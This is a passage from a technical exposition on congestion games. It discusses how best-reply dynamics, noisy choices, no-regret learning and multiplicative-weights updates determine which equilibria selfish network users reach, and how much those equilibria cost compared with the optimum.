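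In this game, a simple local rule for choosing which job moves next always leads to the best outcome. If the most loaded machine has at least the cost-minimising load and its jobs can lower their own cost by moving, one of them moves next. Otherwise, a job on the least loaded machine moves. This keeps as many machines as possible in use, which keeps the cost of the equilibrium low.

Sometimes the best-reply requirement prevents a good outcome. Feldman and colleagues give an example with three links, priced 1, 2 and 3, that start with zero, two and three users. Best replies end with everyone on the link priced 2 or everyone on the link priced 3, depending on who moves first. Suppose instead that users may make any move that lowers their cost. One user can leave the link priced 2 for the one priced 3, cutting their cost from 1 to 0.75. The user left behind now pays 2 and can move to the empty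 link for 1, although joining the link priced 3 would be cheaper. Everyone else then follows to the link priced 1. A planner who could suggest moves as well as choose who moves could therefore reach better outcomes, but would have to persuade some users to accept less than their best option.

These scores are all based on the worst starting state, which may be rare. They also cover only deterministic rules for choosing the mover. In the first example, choosing the mover uniformly at random from the four users would lead to the equilibrium with the higher social cost one time in four, for an average social cost of 1.725. Feldman and colleagues leave open how well random rules perform in general.

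### Joining an empty network

In many networks, users join one at a time, so there is no initial state. If the four users arrive at two empty links priced 3.9 and 1, the first takes the cheaper link and the other three join it. The equilibrium in which all four share the expensive link still exists, but users who arrive this way cannot reach it.

Chekuri, Chuzhoy and colleagues (2006), in *Non-Cooperative Multicast and Facility Location Games*, studied how far this protection extends when n users connect to the same source over two-way links. Each user chooses the cheapest route on arrival, given who is already there. Once everyone has arrived, the users make best replies until they reach an equilibrium. Chekuri and colleagues proved that the final cost is at most of order √n · log² n times the optimum, which is less than n times the optimum when n is large.

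Charikar, Karloff and colleagues lowered this limit to order log³ n in *Online Multicast with Egalitarian Cost Sharing*. Their proof uses the fact that every newcomer can build a connection to an earlier user and then follow that user's route. This costs at most the distance between the two, plus what the earlier user paid on arrival, minus half the price of any links that the earlier user was the first to use. So if one user has just paid for a long new link, a neighbour who arrives later will usually prefer to share it. From this they showed that the total cost just after the arrivals is at most order log² n times the optimum. The potential is at most H_n times that cost, and later best replies can only lower the potential, so the final bound has a third logarithm. They also found cases where the equilibrium costs order log n times the optimum even when users start from an empty network.

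The guarantee also depends on users sharing a common source. In one example without a common source, any two of ten towns can be joined by a direct link, and the links have slightly different prices, all close to 1. Each of the 45 pairs of towns has a user who needs to connect them, and users arrive in order of the price of their direct link, highest first. A newcomer could go through a third town and pay half the price of two existing links, but both of those links are slightly more expensive than the direct one, so the newcomer builds the direct link. The users end up paying for all 45 links when nine would connect every town. Those with the most expensive links would then gain by switching, so the example describes the outcome before users adjust, not the equilibrium they reach.

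Starting from an empty network also helps when costs rise with load, but by less. With linear costs, one round of best replies from a bad state can still leave the ratio of the social cost to the optimum proportional to n. If users instead arrive one at a time and never switch, the ratio is at most about 4.24, according to *The Online Best Reply Algorithm for Resource Allocation Problems* (Klimm, Schmand and Tönnis, 2018). This is worse than the 5/2 limit for equilibria because early arrivals cannot react to later ones. For example, a driver with a choice of two roads may take the slightly faster one just before someone arrives who can only use that road. Allowing the first driver to switch afterwards would solve this problem.

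An empty start alone gives little protection when costs rise steeply with congestion. For polynomial costs of degree d, Klimm and colleagues cite examples in which the ratio is at least (d + 1)^(d+1), or 3,125 for the fourth-power costs common in traffic models. These are worst cases, not estimates for real roads.

### When users leave again

Users can end up at the expensive equilibrium if others arrive before them and later leave. Suppose six temporary users arrive first and can use only the link priced 3.9. The four permanent users then arrive and choose the same link, since even the first of them pays only 0.56 there, compared with 1 on the cheap link. When the temporary users leave, each permanent user pays 0.975 and none will move alone. The permanent users could not have reached this equilibrium if only they had arrived.

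Comparing the final cost with what the four permanent users needed may be unfair, because the temporary users needed the expensive link anyway. Chawla, Naor and colleagues (2016), in *Timing Matters*, therefore compare the final cost with that of the cheapest network connecting every location where a user might appear. Even then, arrivals and departures can lead to an equilibrium that costs on the order of n^(1/3) times as much, where n is the number of locations. In their construction, temporary users make a long separate route look cheap to each permanent user who arrives, and then leave. Repeating this produces many separate routes where neighbours could have shared one.

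The construction works because nobody adjusts between arrivals and departures. Chawla and colleagues proved that if a planner can restore equilibrium after each batch, by choosing which users make which improving moves, the final cost is at most of order log n times the cost of the cheapest network. Every move lowers the cost of the user who makes it, but the planner needs enough time between batches for the moves to finish.

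The outcome is harder to predict when users adjust while others are still arriving and no planner chooses the moves. For arrivals in random order, Charikar and colleagues proved an upper bound of √n times a power of log n, whatever the order of the moves between arrivals. They conjectured that the bound can be lowered to a power of log n, even when users arrive in the worst possible order. The example in *Timing Matters* doesn't refute this conjecture because it relies on users leaving.

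## Would adjustment reach the worst equilibria?

The price of anarchy is based on the worst equilibrium, even if users would never reach it. The affine games that reach the limit of 5/2 are so finely balanced that most ways of adjusting lead users away from the bad equilibrium. But some equilibria that are only slightly less costly are harder to escape.

### The game that attains 5/2

Christodoulou and Koutsoupias devised a game with three users whose worst equilibrium costs exactly 5/2 times the optimum, and Roughgarden derives it from a general recipe for worst cases. The game has six resources, and each costs its load. Every user has a short option with two resources and a long option with three:

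| User | Short option | Long option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | g1, h1 | g2, h2, h3 |
| 2 | g2, h2 | g3, h3, h1 |
| 3 | g3, h3 | g1, h1, h2 |

If everyone takes the short option, no two users share a resource, so each user has a cost of 2 and the social cost is 6. If everyone takes the long option, each g has one user and each h has two, so each user has a cost of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 and the social cost is 15.

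The second state is an equilibrium, but only just. A user who switched alone to the short option would share its g with one other user and its h with two, and would pay 2 + 3 = 5, the same as before. Suppose user 1 switches anyway:

| Mover | Mover's cost | Φ | Social cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | – | 12 | 15 |
| User 1 | 5 to 5 | 12 | 16 |
| User 2 | 5 to 3 | 10 | 13 |
| User 3 | 6 to 2 | 6 | 6 |

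User 1 gains nothing by switching, but the switch makes the short option better than the long one for both other users. They then switch too, and play reaches the optimum, which is a strict equilibrium.

Rosenthal's potential, Φ, is 12 when at most one user takes the short option, 10 when two do and 6 when all three do. The bad equilibrium therefore has the highest potential in the game, so no strictly improving move can lead into it. If indifferent users stay put, play ends there only if it starts there. Suppose instead that each turn goes to a random user, who tosses a coin when their options tie. Users who start at the bad equilibrium then take four turns on average to reach a state from which they cannot return.

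### Gradual learning

Users may also adjust by degrees, changing the probability with which they choose each option. Let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be the probabilities that the three users take their short options. For user 1, the long option then costs 2q₂ + 2q₃ more than the short one on average, and the expected potential is

Φ = 12 − 2(q₁q₂ + q₁q₃ + q₂q₃).

If at least two users have some chance of taking the short option, Φ is already below 12. A process that keeps lowering Φ from there can never approach the bad equilibrium.

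Piliouras and colleagues prove that something similar happens in both standard games that attain 5/2. At the bad equilibrium, each user's two options have equal cost, so a small change in one user's probability doesn't change Φ. Φ also has no curvature along any single user's probability, because that probability doesn't affect what either option would cost the user. The curvatures along the main directions must therefore add up to zero. So if Φ curves at all, it curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, which makes the equilibrium a saddle. Piliouras and colleagues check that Φ does curve in these games, and that users can move in a downward direction while keeping their probabilities between 0 and 1.

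The other standard game, due to Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, has three towns, U, V and W, and four drivers, who travel from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V respectively. Each can go direct or through the third town. Roads into U have zero cost, and the cost to each driver of using any other road is the number of drivers on it. If everyone goes direct, the social cost is 4. If everyone goes through the third town, two drivers have a cost of 3 and two have a cost of 2, for a total of 10, and again nobody gains or loses by switching alone. Φ is 8 at this equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, but it is 9 in two other states. The bad equilibrium is therefore a saddle point of Φ, which learners coming down from a higher state may approach before they turn towards the optimum.

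The set of starting states from which a process ends at a given equilibrium is that equilibrium's basin of attraction. For a broad class of smooth learning rules, Piliouras and colleagues prove that the bad equilibrium's basin has measure zero in both games, so a randomly chosen start would almost surely lead elsewhere. The proof does not cover the replicator dynamics, in which the probability *p* of an option changes at the rate

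dp/dt = p · (user's average cost − cost of the option).

The replicator dynamics are the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a learning rule that shrinks the probability of each option by a factor that grows with its recent cost. Piliouras and colleagues prove that the bad equilibrium is unstable under these dynamics in both games. In the three-user game, they also prove that users never approach it if they start with some chance of choosing each option. In the four-driver game, instability alone does not rule out a sizeable set of starting points that still lead there.

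Users can also take a long time to leave an unstable equilibrium, because the options cost almost the same near it and users have little reason to switch. Suppose the three users follow the replicator dynamics and each starts with a 1% chance of taking the short option. They need about 26 units of time to raise this chance to 50%, and then only 1.4 more to reach 99%. If they start at 0.1%, reaching 50% takes about 251 units.

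Some reasonable learning rules also do not lead users away from the bad equilibrium. Users who repeat it every day satisfy the definition of no-regret learning, since no fixed choice would have given any of them a lower cost.

### How much depends on the ties

Hill, Collins and Brown (2026), in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*, prove that such ties occur in every game that attains the worst possible ratio for its class, if costs are convex and never fall with load. In games without tolls, we can see why from the smoothness argument behind the 5/2 bound. Let *s* be an equilibrium and *s*\* the optimum. Then

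C(s) ≤ Σ_i C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) ≤ λ · C(s\*) + μ · C(s),

where the middle term adds up what each user would pay after switching alone to their optimal strategy. If C(s) is as large as the bound allows, the left and right sides are equal, so the middle term equals C(s) too. Since no user's cost can fall by switching, and the total does not rise, every user must be indifferent.

The theorem also covers games with tolls, if each road's toll depends only on that road's load and cost function. For these games, Hill and colleagues use a linear program to search for the worst game. If any user strictly preferred the equilibrium, that slack would allow the optimum to have an even lower cost, so the game would not be the worst one.

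They measure how firmly users prefer an equilibrium by its stability margin,

S = (Σ_i C_i(s\*_i, s_−i) − C(s)) / C(s).

A margin of 0.1 means that if each user switched alone to their optimal strategy, their costs after those separate switches would add up to 10% more than the social cost at equilibrium. The smoothness inequality then gives

C(s) ≤ λ/(1 − μ + S) · C(s\*),

a limit that Hill and colleagues credit to earlier work by Seaton and Brown. With affine costs it is 5/(2 + 3S), which is 2.5 at a margin of zero, 2.17 at 10% and 1.43 at 50%. At 100% the limit is 1, so the equilibrium must be optimal. Hill and colleagues' linear program gives a lower limit for some margins, though they have not proved that its limits are exact.

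Their conclusion that games with the worst ratio need fine-tuning, and are therefore unlikely to arise, holds only for the exact ratio. A slightly lower ratio needs no fine-tuning. Adding 0.1 to the cost of each short option in the three-user game makes the bad equilibrium strict, so it remains an equilibrium after small changes to any of the costs. Its social cost is 15 and the optimum is 6.3, a ratio of 2.38.

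Whether users reach this strict equilibrium depends on how they adjust. Suppose all three adjust gradually and at the same time, each shifting towards the option that currently has the lower average cost. For each user, that is the short option whenever the other two users' probabilities of taking it add up to more than 5%. If this condition holds for all three users at the start, it continues to hold and they reach the optimum. Fewer than 0.4% of starting probabilities fail to meet it, which supports Piliouras and colleagues' claim that the bad equilibrium's basin is still negligible after a small change in costs.

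Best-reply dynamics, by contrast, ends at the bad equilibrium a quarter of the time if play starts from one of the eight states at random and each mover is chosen at random from those who want to switch. Play starts at that equilibrium with probability 1/8. With probability 3/8, it starts with exactly one user on the short option. That user can save 0.1 by leaving, and each of the others can save 1.9 by joining, but all three are equally likely to move first. If the lone user moves first, play stops at the bad equilibrium. Gradual learners usually avoid this because the other two start shifting towards the short option before the lone user has abandoned it.

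### Averaging over starting points

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, propose a measure that gives little weight to equilibria with small basins. They choose the users' starting probabilities uniformly at random, run the replicator dynamics, and average the social cost of the equilibria reached. Dividing this average by the lowest possible social cost gives the average price of anarchy. In games with payoffs instead of costs, the ratio is the best total payoff divided by the average one.

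The measure makes sense only if play converges. Panageas and Piliouras prove that with linear costs (their definition allows a constant term), play converges from every starting point, even in games with a continuum of equilibria. They also prove that almost every starting point leads to a weakly stable equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, if two users are choosing at random and one settles on a single option, the other remains indifferent.

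Their results cover four kinds of game, all with a price of stability of 1:

| Game | Average price of anarchy | Price of anarchy, pure equilibria | Price of anarchy, including mixed equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| N users, N identical machines | 1 | 1 | grows like log N / log log N |
| Identical users, machines with linear costs | at most 1.5 | 1 | grows at least like log N / log log N |
| Two users who gain by matching | between 1.15 and 1.21 at worst | grows like w | grows like w |
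| The same game on a star | between 1.15 and 1.42 at worst | grows like w | grows like w |

In the first two rows, social cost is the makespan, the cost of the most expensive machine, which is the highest load when each machine's cost equals its load. The choice of measure can greatly change how costly an equilibrium appears. If N users each pick one of N identical machines at random, they are at a mixed equilibrium, and the expected highest load grows without limit as N grows. But each user's expected cost is only 1 + (N − 1)/N, so the expected sum of costs is less than twice the optimum.

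Piliouras and colleagues give another reason to dislike this mixed equilibrium. Each user's expected cost is as high as if the others conspired to maximise it and the user chose the best defence. The equilibrium isn't weakly stable, however, because once one user settles on a machine, the others prefer to avoid that machine. All the pure equilibria in the first two rows have the lowest makespan, so these rows provide no evidence that users avoid bad pure equilibria.

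The other two rows do. In the two-user game, users receive 1 each if both choose A, *w* each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. On a star, a central user plays this game with every other user. When *w* is 100, the worse equilibrium of the two-user game gives each user a hundredth of what the better one does. But few starting points lead to it, so the average price of anarchy is at most (w² + w)/(w² + 1), or about 1.01.

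The worse equilibrium can also have the larger basin. In the Stag Hunt, a standard game about cooperation, two hunters get 5 each if both hunt a stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 4 and the stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter gains 1 by matching a partner who hunts the stag and 2 by matching one who hunts hares. These gains are the same as in the matching game with *w* = 2, so the replicator dynamics follows the same paths in both games, and 74% of starts lead to the equilibrium with the larger gain. That is the better equilibrium in the matching game, where the average price of anarchy is about 1.15, but the worse one in the Stag Hunt, where the average is about 1.79.

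The average also depends on how likely each start is. In the earlier example, ten firms share the rent of a link costing 10 or one costing 90, and the price of anarchy is 9. If each firm starts on a random link and random firms then make best replies, they all end up on the expensive link only about 0.2% of the time, and the average ratio is about 1.016. But if the expensive link was built first, all ten firms may already be on it when the cheap one opens, and none will switch alone. Panageas and Piliouras's definition allows any distribution of starts, so someone who knows a network's history can use a distribution that reflects it instead of a uniform one.

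### Noisy best replies

Users sometimes make mistakes or try something new, and this can dislodge them even from a strict equilibrium. In a common model, called logit dynamics, a randomly chosen user reconsiders their choice at each step. They pick each option with probability proportional to

exp(−β × the option's cost, given what everyone else is doing).

When β is 0, users choose completely at random, and as β grows their choices approach best replies. When β is 1, a user picks an option about 37% as often as one that costs 1 less.

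In the long run, the share of time that play spends in a state *s* is proportional to exp(−βΦ(s)). If two states *s* and *s*′ differ only in user *i*'s choice, the chance of moving from *s* to *s*′, divided by the chance of moving back, is exp(−β(C_i(s′) − C_i(s))). User *i*'s cost changes by the same amount as Φ, so this ratio equals exp(−βΦ(s′))/exp(−βΦ(s)). When play spends time in the states in these proportions, moves between any two states are equally frequent in both directions, so the proportions stay the same. This argument requires that users revise one at a time.

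In the original three-user game with β = 1, play spends about 94% of its time at the optimum and 0.2% at the bad equilibrium. As β grows, the noise vanishes and play spends nearly all its time in the states with the lowest potential. States that keep a positive share of the time in this limit are called stochastically stable. *The Price of Stochastic Anarchy*, by Chung, Ligett and colleagues, proposed using these states instead of all equilibria to measure the inefficiency of selfish play. *On the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Asadpour and Saberi, 2009) studied the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost among equilibria that minimise the potential. *Tighter Bounds on the Inefficiency Ratio of Stable Equilibria* (2015) narrowed the bounds on this ratio for load balancing, where users choose among machines, but did not find its exact value.

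The state with the lowest potential need not have the lowest social cost. With affine costs, Φ depends partly on how long each user's route would take if the roads were otherwise empty, so noise can lead users to routes that are quick when empty, even if they are slow once everyone uses them.

Suppose Ana and Ben can each cross a bridge or take a detour. The bridge and two narrow lanes each take 4 minutes to drive if one of them uses it and 8 if both do. Ana reaches the bridge by lane 1 and Ben by lane 2. Ana's detour uses lane 2 and Ben's uses lane 1, and each detour also includes 7 minutes on a road the other driver never uses.

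| | Each driver's time | Time after switching alone | Social cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both take detours | 11 | 12 | 22 | 22 |
| Both cross the bridge | 12 | 15 | 24 | 20 |

Both states are strict equilibria, and both drivers would be better off on the detours. But under logit dynamics with β = 1 per minute, both drivers are on the bridge 81% of the time and both are on the detours only 11% of the time.

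Even so, choosing the lowest-potential state considerably improves the worst-case guarantee, because the earlier bounds on the price of stability also hold for that state. The guarantee falls from 2.5 to 1.577 with affine costs, and from n to the harmonic number H_n when n users share fixed prices.

Users may have to wait a very long time to benefit from this. Suppose ten firms share a link that rents for 20 and could all use one that rents for 10. Each pays 2, but the first to switch would pay 10, and three firms must switch at a loss before a fourth can gain. Logit dynamics takes about 16,000 revisions on average to bring all ten to the cheaper link with β = 1, and more than 900 million with β = 2. With less noise, the firms eventually spend more time on the cheaper link, but they take much longer to get there.

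### Costly equilibria that remain

Best-reply dynamics that reach a strict equilibrium stay there, even if its basin is small, and when users share fixed prices that equilibrium can be very costly. Suppose 1,000 users are all on a link priced 500, and another link is priced 1. Each pays 0.50 but would pay 1 after switching alone, so the stability margin is 100%. That margin would guarantee an optimal outcome in an affine game, but here the equilibrium costs 500 times the optimum. Despite the large margin, two users could break the equilibrium by switching together. They would each still pay 0.50, and everyone else would then want to follow.

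Even the best equilibrium can be costly, which limits how far stability arguments can lower the price of anarchy. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005), in *On the price of anarchy and stability of correlated equilibria*, constructed affine games in which the best equilibrium costs about 1.577 times the optimum, so stability arguments can remove only part of the gap between 1 and 2.5. In non-atomic networks where costs never fall with load, these arguments cannot lower the price of anarchy at all, because all equilibria have the same social cost.

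Braess's network with four drivers has only one equilibrium, in which each trip takes 80 minutes. Random mistakes would shorten the average trip by keeping some drivers off the link. If all four chose among the three routes at random, the average trip would take 70 minutes.

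## What happens when many users switch at once?

Best-reply dynamics in a congestion game converge because users switch one at a time. Commuters, however, choose their routes at about the same time each morning, based mostly on earlier days' traffic. If enough of them switch to avoid the same delay, they can just move it to another road.

### Replying to yesterday's traffic

In the earlier example, five drivers choose between roads A and B, and the cost of each road is the number of drivers on it. Yesterday four drivers took A and one took B. If one driver switches from A to B today, that driver's cost falls from 4 to 2 and Rosenthal's potential, Φ, falls from 11 to 9. If all four switch, everyone is on B, each driver's cost is 5, and Φ rises to 15. The next day all five expect a cost of 1 on the empty road A, so they all move there and their cost is 5 again. As long as they reply to the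 previous day's traffic, they will all keep switching roads every day.

The potential argument fails because each driver's expected saving is correct only if nobody else moves. The four drivers each expect to save 2, but we cannot add these savings up. When all four move from A to B, A's part of Φ falls by 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and B's part rises by 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14, so Φ rises by 4.

Drivers can herd in this way without communicating if they see the same information. Po and Yeung (2024), in *Re-routing game*, model a road network where a planner recommends routes that minimise the social cost. Some drivers follow the advice, while the others each take the lowest-cost route given the traffic that the planner recommended. These greedy drivers' choices are often strongly correlated because they all see the same lightly used roads. Po and Yeung show that an approximation based on average behaviour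 does not capture this correlation and gives inaccurate estimates of the resulting costs.

### Learning without regret

A more cautious driver would take many past days into account. One way to judge such a driver is by regret, the driver's average cost so far minus the average cost of the best single route in hindsight. In the example above, a driver who moves with the crowd has a cost of 5 every day. If that driver had stayed on A while the other four kept alternating, the cost would have been 5 on half the days and 1 on the rest, an average of 3. The driver's regret is therefore 2 per day. A no-regret learning rule brings regret down to zero or below over time, whatever the other drivers do.

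Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010), in *Routing Without Regret*, proved that traffic in non-atomic networks approaches equilibrium if all drivers learn in this way, even if they use different rules. The result requires that no road's cost rises too steeply. On all but a small fraction of days, only a small fraction of drivers could save more than a small amount by switching. There can be exceptions because drivers following no-regret rules may occasionally try a poor route, and many may do so on the same day.

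The proof is short for average traffic when costs are linear. Take the average load on each road over many days.

1. A road's cost at its average load equals its average cost, because costs are linear.
2. The social cost of the average traffic is at most the average of the daily social costs, because load times cost is a convex function of load.
3. Since regret is small, the average daily cost is barely above the average cost of the best fixed routes.
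4. By step 1, those routes are also the cheapest ones given the average traffic.

Under the average traffic, drivers' travel times are therefore barely longer than they would be on the fastest routes, so the average traffic is close to equilibrium. Blum and colleagues extend the result to individual days by showing that large swings in the roads' travel times would leave drivers with regret.

They also give an example where costs jump and the daily result fails. One link has zero cost until it carries a third of the traffic, and the other has zero cost until it carries two thirds. Above these loads, each has a cost of 1. The equilibrium has zero cost but requires traffic to split exactly one third to two thirds. No-regret drivers oscillate around this split. Each link has a cost of 1 on about half the days, so no fixed choice would have been much better, yet every day at least a third of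 the drivers incur a cost of 1 that the equilibrium split would avoid.

Even without jumps, the guarantee allows slow convergence. For parallel roads and efficient learning rules, the upper bound on the number of days grows like 1/ε⁸, where ε measures both the fraction of bad days and the remaining distance from equilibrium. Halving ε therefore multiplies the bound by 256, though real learners may be much faster.

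### Multiplicative weights

Multiplicative weights is the best-known rule of this kind. Each day, a user multiplies the probability of each option by (1 − ε)^cost, where the step size ε is between 0 and 1, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a driver is equally likely to take either of two roads, which turn out to cost 1 and 2, and ε is 0.1. The probabilities shrink to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405, and rescaling gives about 53% and 47%.

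When users change their behaviour only slightly each day, yesterday's costs remain a good guide to today's. Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009) proved in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games* that users who adjust by multiplicative weights in small steps end up at a pure equilibrium in almost all atomic congestion games. This is often much better than no-regret learning in general can guarantee. When users choose among parallel links that each cost their load, Blum and colleagues show only that each user's average cost is at most slightly above what it would be if everyone chose at random. With two drivers and two roads, choosing at random costs each driver 1.5 on average. Small-step multiplicative weights leads them to different roads, at a cost of 1 each, unless they begin with exactly the same probabilities.

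With large steps, the drivers' choices may never settle. In *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) studied the same two drivers with each road's delay equal to half its load and ε = 1 − e⁻¹⁰, which is almost 1. If both drivers begin with the same probability of taking road 1, that probability almost always ends up alternating between about 14.5% and 85.5%. With unequal roads, they found cycles of every length and chaos.

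However, a small difference between the two drivers is enough to break this cycle. If one starts at 86% and the other at 85%, the difference grows, and after six days each has a road almost to themselves. A large crowd can't escape the cycle as easily.

Palaiopanos and colleagues also found that a small change to the rule makes the expected potential fall every day until play stops changing. Users multiply each probability by 1 − ε × cost instead of (1 − ε)^cost. The result holds in every congestion game, even if users have different step sizes and all update at once. The proof uses an inequality by Baum and Eagon, which shows that the value of a polynomial with non-negative coefficients rises if we multiply each variable by the polynomial's slope in that variable and then rescale. The modified rule is exactly this update for a constant minus the expected potential, which is a polynomial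 of this kind.

The modified rule limits the step size ε. The factor 1 − ε × cost must stay positive, so ε must be below 1 divided by the highest cost a user could ever face. If a driver's trip could take up to 100 minutes, for example, ε must be below 1% per minute. The rule therefore guarantees convergence partly by ruling out strong reactions.

### Two roads and a continuum of drivers

*The Route to Chaos in Routing Games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) analyses a continuum of drivers using the original rule with a fixed step. The drivers, whose total traffic is N, choose between two roads, and a share x takes road 1. The costs are (1 − b)Nx on road 1 and bN(1 − x) on road 2, so they are equal when x = b. This split is the only equilibrium, and it minimises social cost, so the price of anarchy is 1.

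Road 1 costs N(x − b) more than road 2. Putting this difference into multiplicative weights gives the next day's share:

x' = x / (x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))), where a = N · ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For small steps, *a* is about Nε, so it depends on both the amount of traffic and how strongly drivers react. More traffic has the same effect as stronger reactions because it increases the difference in cost that a given imbalance produces.

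To see when traffic settles, we can use the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). The rule lowers it by a(x − b) each day. Near the equilibrium, a small deviation δ in x changes the log odds by δ/(b(1 − b)). The next day's deviation is therefore

δ' = (1 − a·b(1 − b)) · δ.

Deviations shrink if the factor in front of δ is between −1 and 1, which means that

a < 2/(b(1 − b)).

For an even split, the limit on *a* is 8. When *a* is between 4 and 8, traffic overshoots the even split each day, but by less and less. Above 8, small deviations grow. If *a* is 12, the factor is −2, so a small imbalance doubles and changes sides every day. Starting from 51% on road 1, the share on the following days is 48%, 54%, 42%, 65%, 23%, 88%, 7% and then 93%.

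After that, the shares alternate between about 93% and 7%. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for an even split and any *a* above 8, almost every starting share leads to a two-day cycle of this kind. The two shares add up to 1, and the smaller one, σ, solves (σ/(1 − σ))² = exp(a(σ − ½)).

| *a* | Shares on road 1 on alternate days | Average cost compared with equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or less | 50% | 1 |
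| 9 | 78% and 22% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 86% and 14% | 1.50 |
| 12 | 93% and 7% | 1.74 |
| 16 | 98% and 2% | 1.92 |

As *a* grows, the ratio approaches 2, its value when everyone is on the same road. Raising *a* only a quarter above the limit already increases the average cost by half.

If the equilibrium split is uneven, traffic can behave in more complicated ways. For b = 0.7, the equilibrium becomes unstable when *a* passes about 9.5. As *a* rises further, traffic repeats every two days, then every four, and eventually becomes chaotic. Chotibut and colleagues prove that for every uneven split, a large enough *a* produces cycles of every length and Li–Yorke chaos. Li–Yorke chaos means that there is an uncountable set of starting shares from which any two paths repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and then separate again. That set can be negligibly small, so almost every start may still lead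 to a simple cycle.

Even in chaos, the long-run average share on road 1 is exactly b. The log odds fall by a(x − b) each day, so over T days they fall by *a* times the sum of the daily deviations from b. Because the share never gets arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, the log odds stay within fixed limits, and the average deviation must shrink towards zero as T grows. A researcher who has only monthly traffic counts could therefore find that they match the equilibrium even when the daily shares are never near it.

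### Steeper costs

Piliouras and colleagues extend the result for an even split to two identical roads, each with a cost equal to the p-th power of its load. They show that, with *a* = N^p · ln(1/(1 − ε)), the equilibrium is stable against small disturbances if *a* < 2^(p+1)/p. For p = 1 the limit is 4 instead of 8 because their roads cost twice as much at the same load. Above the limit, traffic ends up in a two-day cycle. As *a* grows, the average cost approaches 2^p times the optimum.

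At an even split each driver's cost is (N/2)^p, but when all drivers take the same road it is N^p, or 2^p times as much. For fourth-power costs the ratio is 16. The price of anarchy for this game is 1, and even the upper bound for all non-atomic networks with such costs is about 2.15.

With fourth-power costs, traffic can oscillate even when *a* is below the limit of 8. If *a* is 7 and 70% of drivers start on one road, the imbalance dies out. But if 80% start there, that road's share ends up alternating between about 94% and 6%, at about 11.5 times the optimal cost. A single day of unusually uneven traffic could therefore set off lasting oscillations on roads that had been stable.

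These ratios are too high for real roads because they assume that an empty road takes no time to travel. In the usual version of the fourth-power formula for travel times, a road at capacity takes 15% longer than an empty one. If two such roads are exactly at capacity under an even split, putting everyone on one of them makes the trip about 3 times as long, rather than 16 times as long. If each road takes 40 minutes when empty and congestion adds a delay proportional to load, up to a maximum of 20 minutes, the ratio is at most 1.2.

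### Step size, demand and waiting time

By the smoothness argument, the long-run cost for no-regret drivers in a non-atomic network with linear costs is at most 4/3 of the optimum. The cost in the two-road model with a = 12 is 1.74 times the optimum, which may seem to contradict this guarantee.

Multiplicative weights with a fixed step is not always a no-regret rule. Its guarantee requires a step that shrinks as the number of days grows. Chotibut and colleagues prove that in the two-road model, average regret is N times the average of (x − b)², so it goes to zero only if the swings die out. When a = 12, a driver who never left road 1 would have an average cost 42% lower than that of the drivers who keep adjusting, because road 1 would be almost empty every other day.

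Drivers could eliminate their regret by using smaller steps, but Chotibut and colleagues argue that this may take far too long. Consider two identical roads, each of which takes 100 minutes if everyone uses it and 50 minutes if drivers split evenly. Here N is 200, so the even split is stable if ε is below about 4% per minute. Traffic therefore oscillates if drivers cut their odds of taking a road by more than about a third when it was ten minutes slower yesterday, which is a strong reaction but not an absurd one.

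If the step on day t is 1/√t, a common choice for no-regret learning, it takes about 650 days to become small enough. If congestion is twice as severe, it takes about four times as long, or about seven years. If the amount of traffic keeps growing in proportion to √t, the steps never become small enough, and traffic can stay chaotic forever.

The usual guarantees hide this problem because they measure costs as a fraction of the worst possible cost. If the worst possible jam in a city would last 100 hours, a regret of 1% means an extra hour per trip. Piliouras and colleagues estimate that with m routes and costs of degree p, the time needed for a small *relative* error grows like m^(2p). With ten routes and fourth-power costs, that is 100 million days, ignoring constant factors.

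These waiting times depend heavily on units, though. If the drivers on the 100-minute roads apply the same rule to hours instead of minutes, they react less strongly to a given delay, and the even split is stable from the second day. We can therefore infer little about the first few years from a no-regret guarantee unless we also know how strongly people react, and the calculations don't show that commuters need years to settle.

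In the model of Piliouras and colleagues, traffic settles fastest when *a* is 2^p/p, half the stability limit. To choose the step size that achieves this, a designer would need to know both total demand and how steeply costs rise, and independent drivers have no reason to coordinate on it. Piliouras and colleagues also cite work that found chaos among groups with different step sizes. They show that projected gradient descent, another standard learning method, can become chaotic too, so the instability does not depend on one particular formula.

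### What lets traffic settle

The simplest remedy is inertia, where some users who would gain by switching stay put. In the example with five drivers, suppose each driver who wants to move tosses a coin and moves only on heads. If all five start on the same road, they reach an equilibrium after 1.6 days on average. A similar rule works in any finite congestion game. There is always some chance that exactly one user moves, which lowers Φ, and a series of such days leads to an equilibrium, where play stops if indifferent users stay put.

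With many drivers, having each one toss a coin to decide whether to switch does not prevent oscillation. Suppose 1,000 drivers use two identical roads and half of those on the busier road switch each day. The load on each road soon alternates between about 667 and 333, and chance is extremely unlikely to end the cycle. If only a tenth switch, the loads alternate between about 526 and 474. This is close to equilibrium, but too many drivers still switch because they ignore how small the gain has become.

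In multiplicative weights, drivers do react less when the gain from switching is smaller, so inertia can stop the swings entirely. If a fraction q of drivers update each day, a small deviation is multiplied daily by 1 − q·a·b(1 − b). With an even split and a = 12, a small imbalance doubles in size each day if everyone updates but halves if only half of the drivers do.

Habit has a similar effect. Suppose half the drivers take road 1 with a probability of 90%, and the other half take road 2 with the same probability. Traffic still splits evenly on average, but the same change in odds moves far fewer people than if every driver were equally likely to take either road, so the stability limit rises from 8 to about 22.

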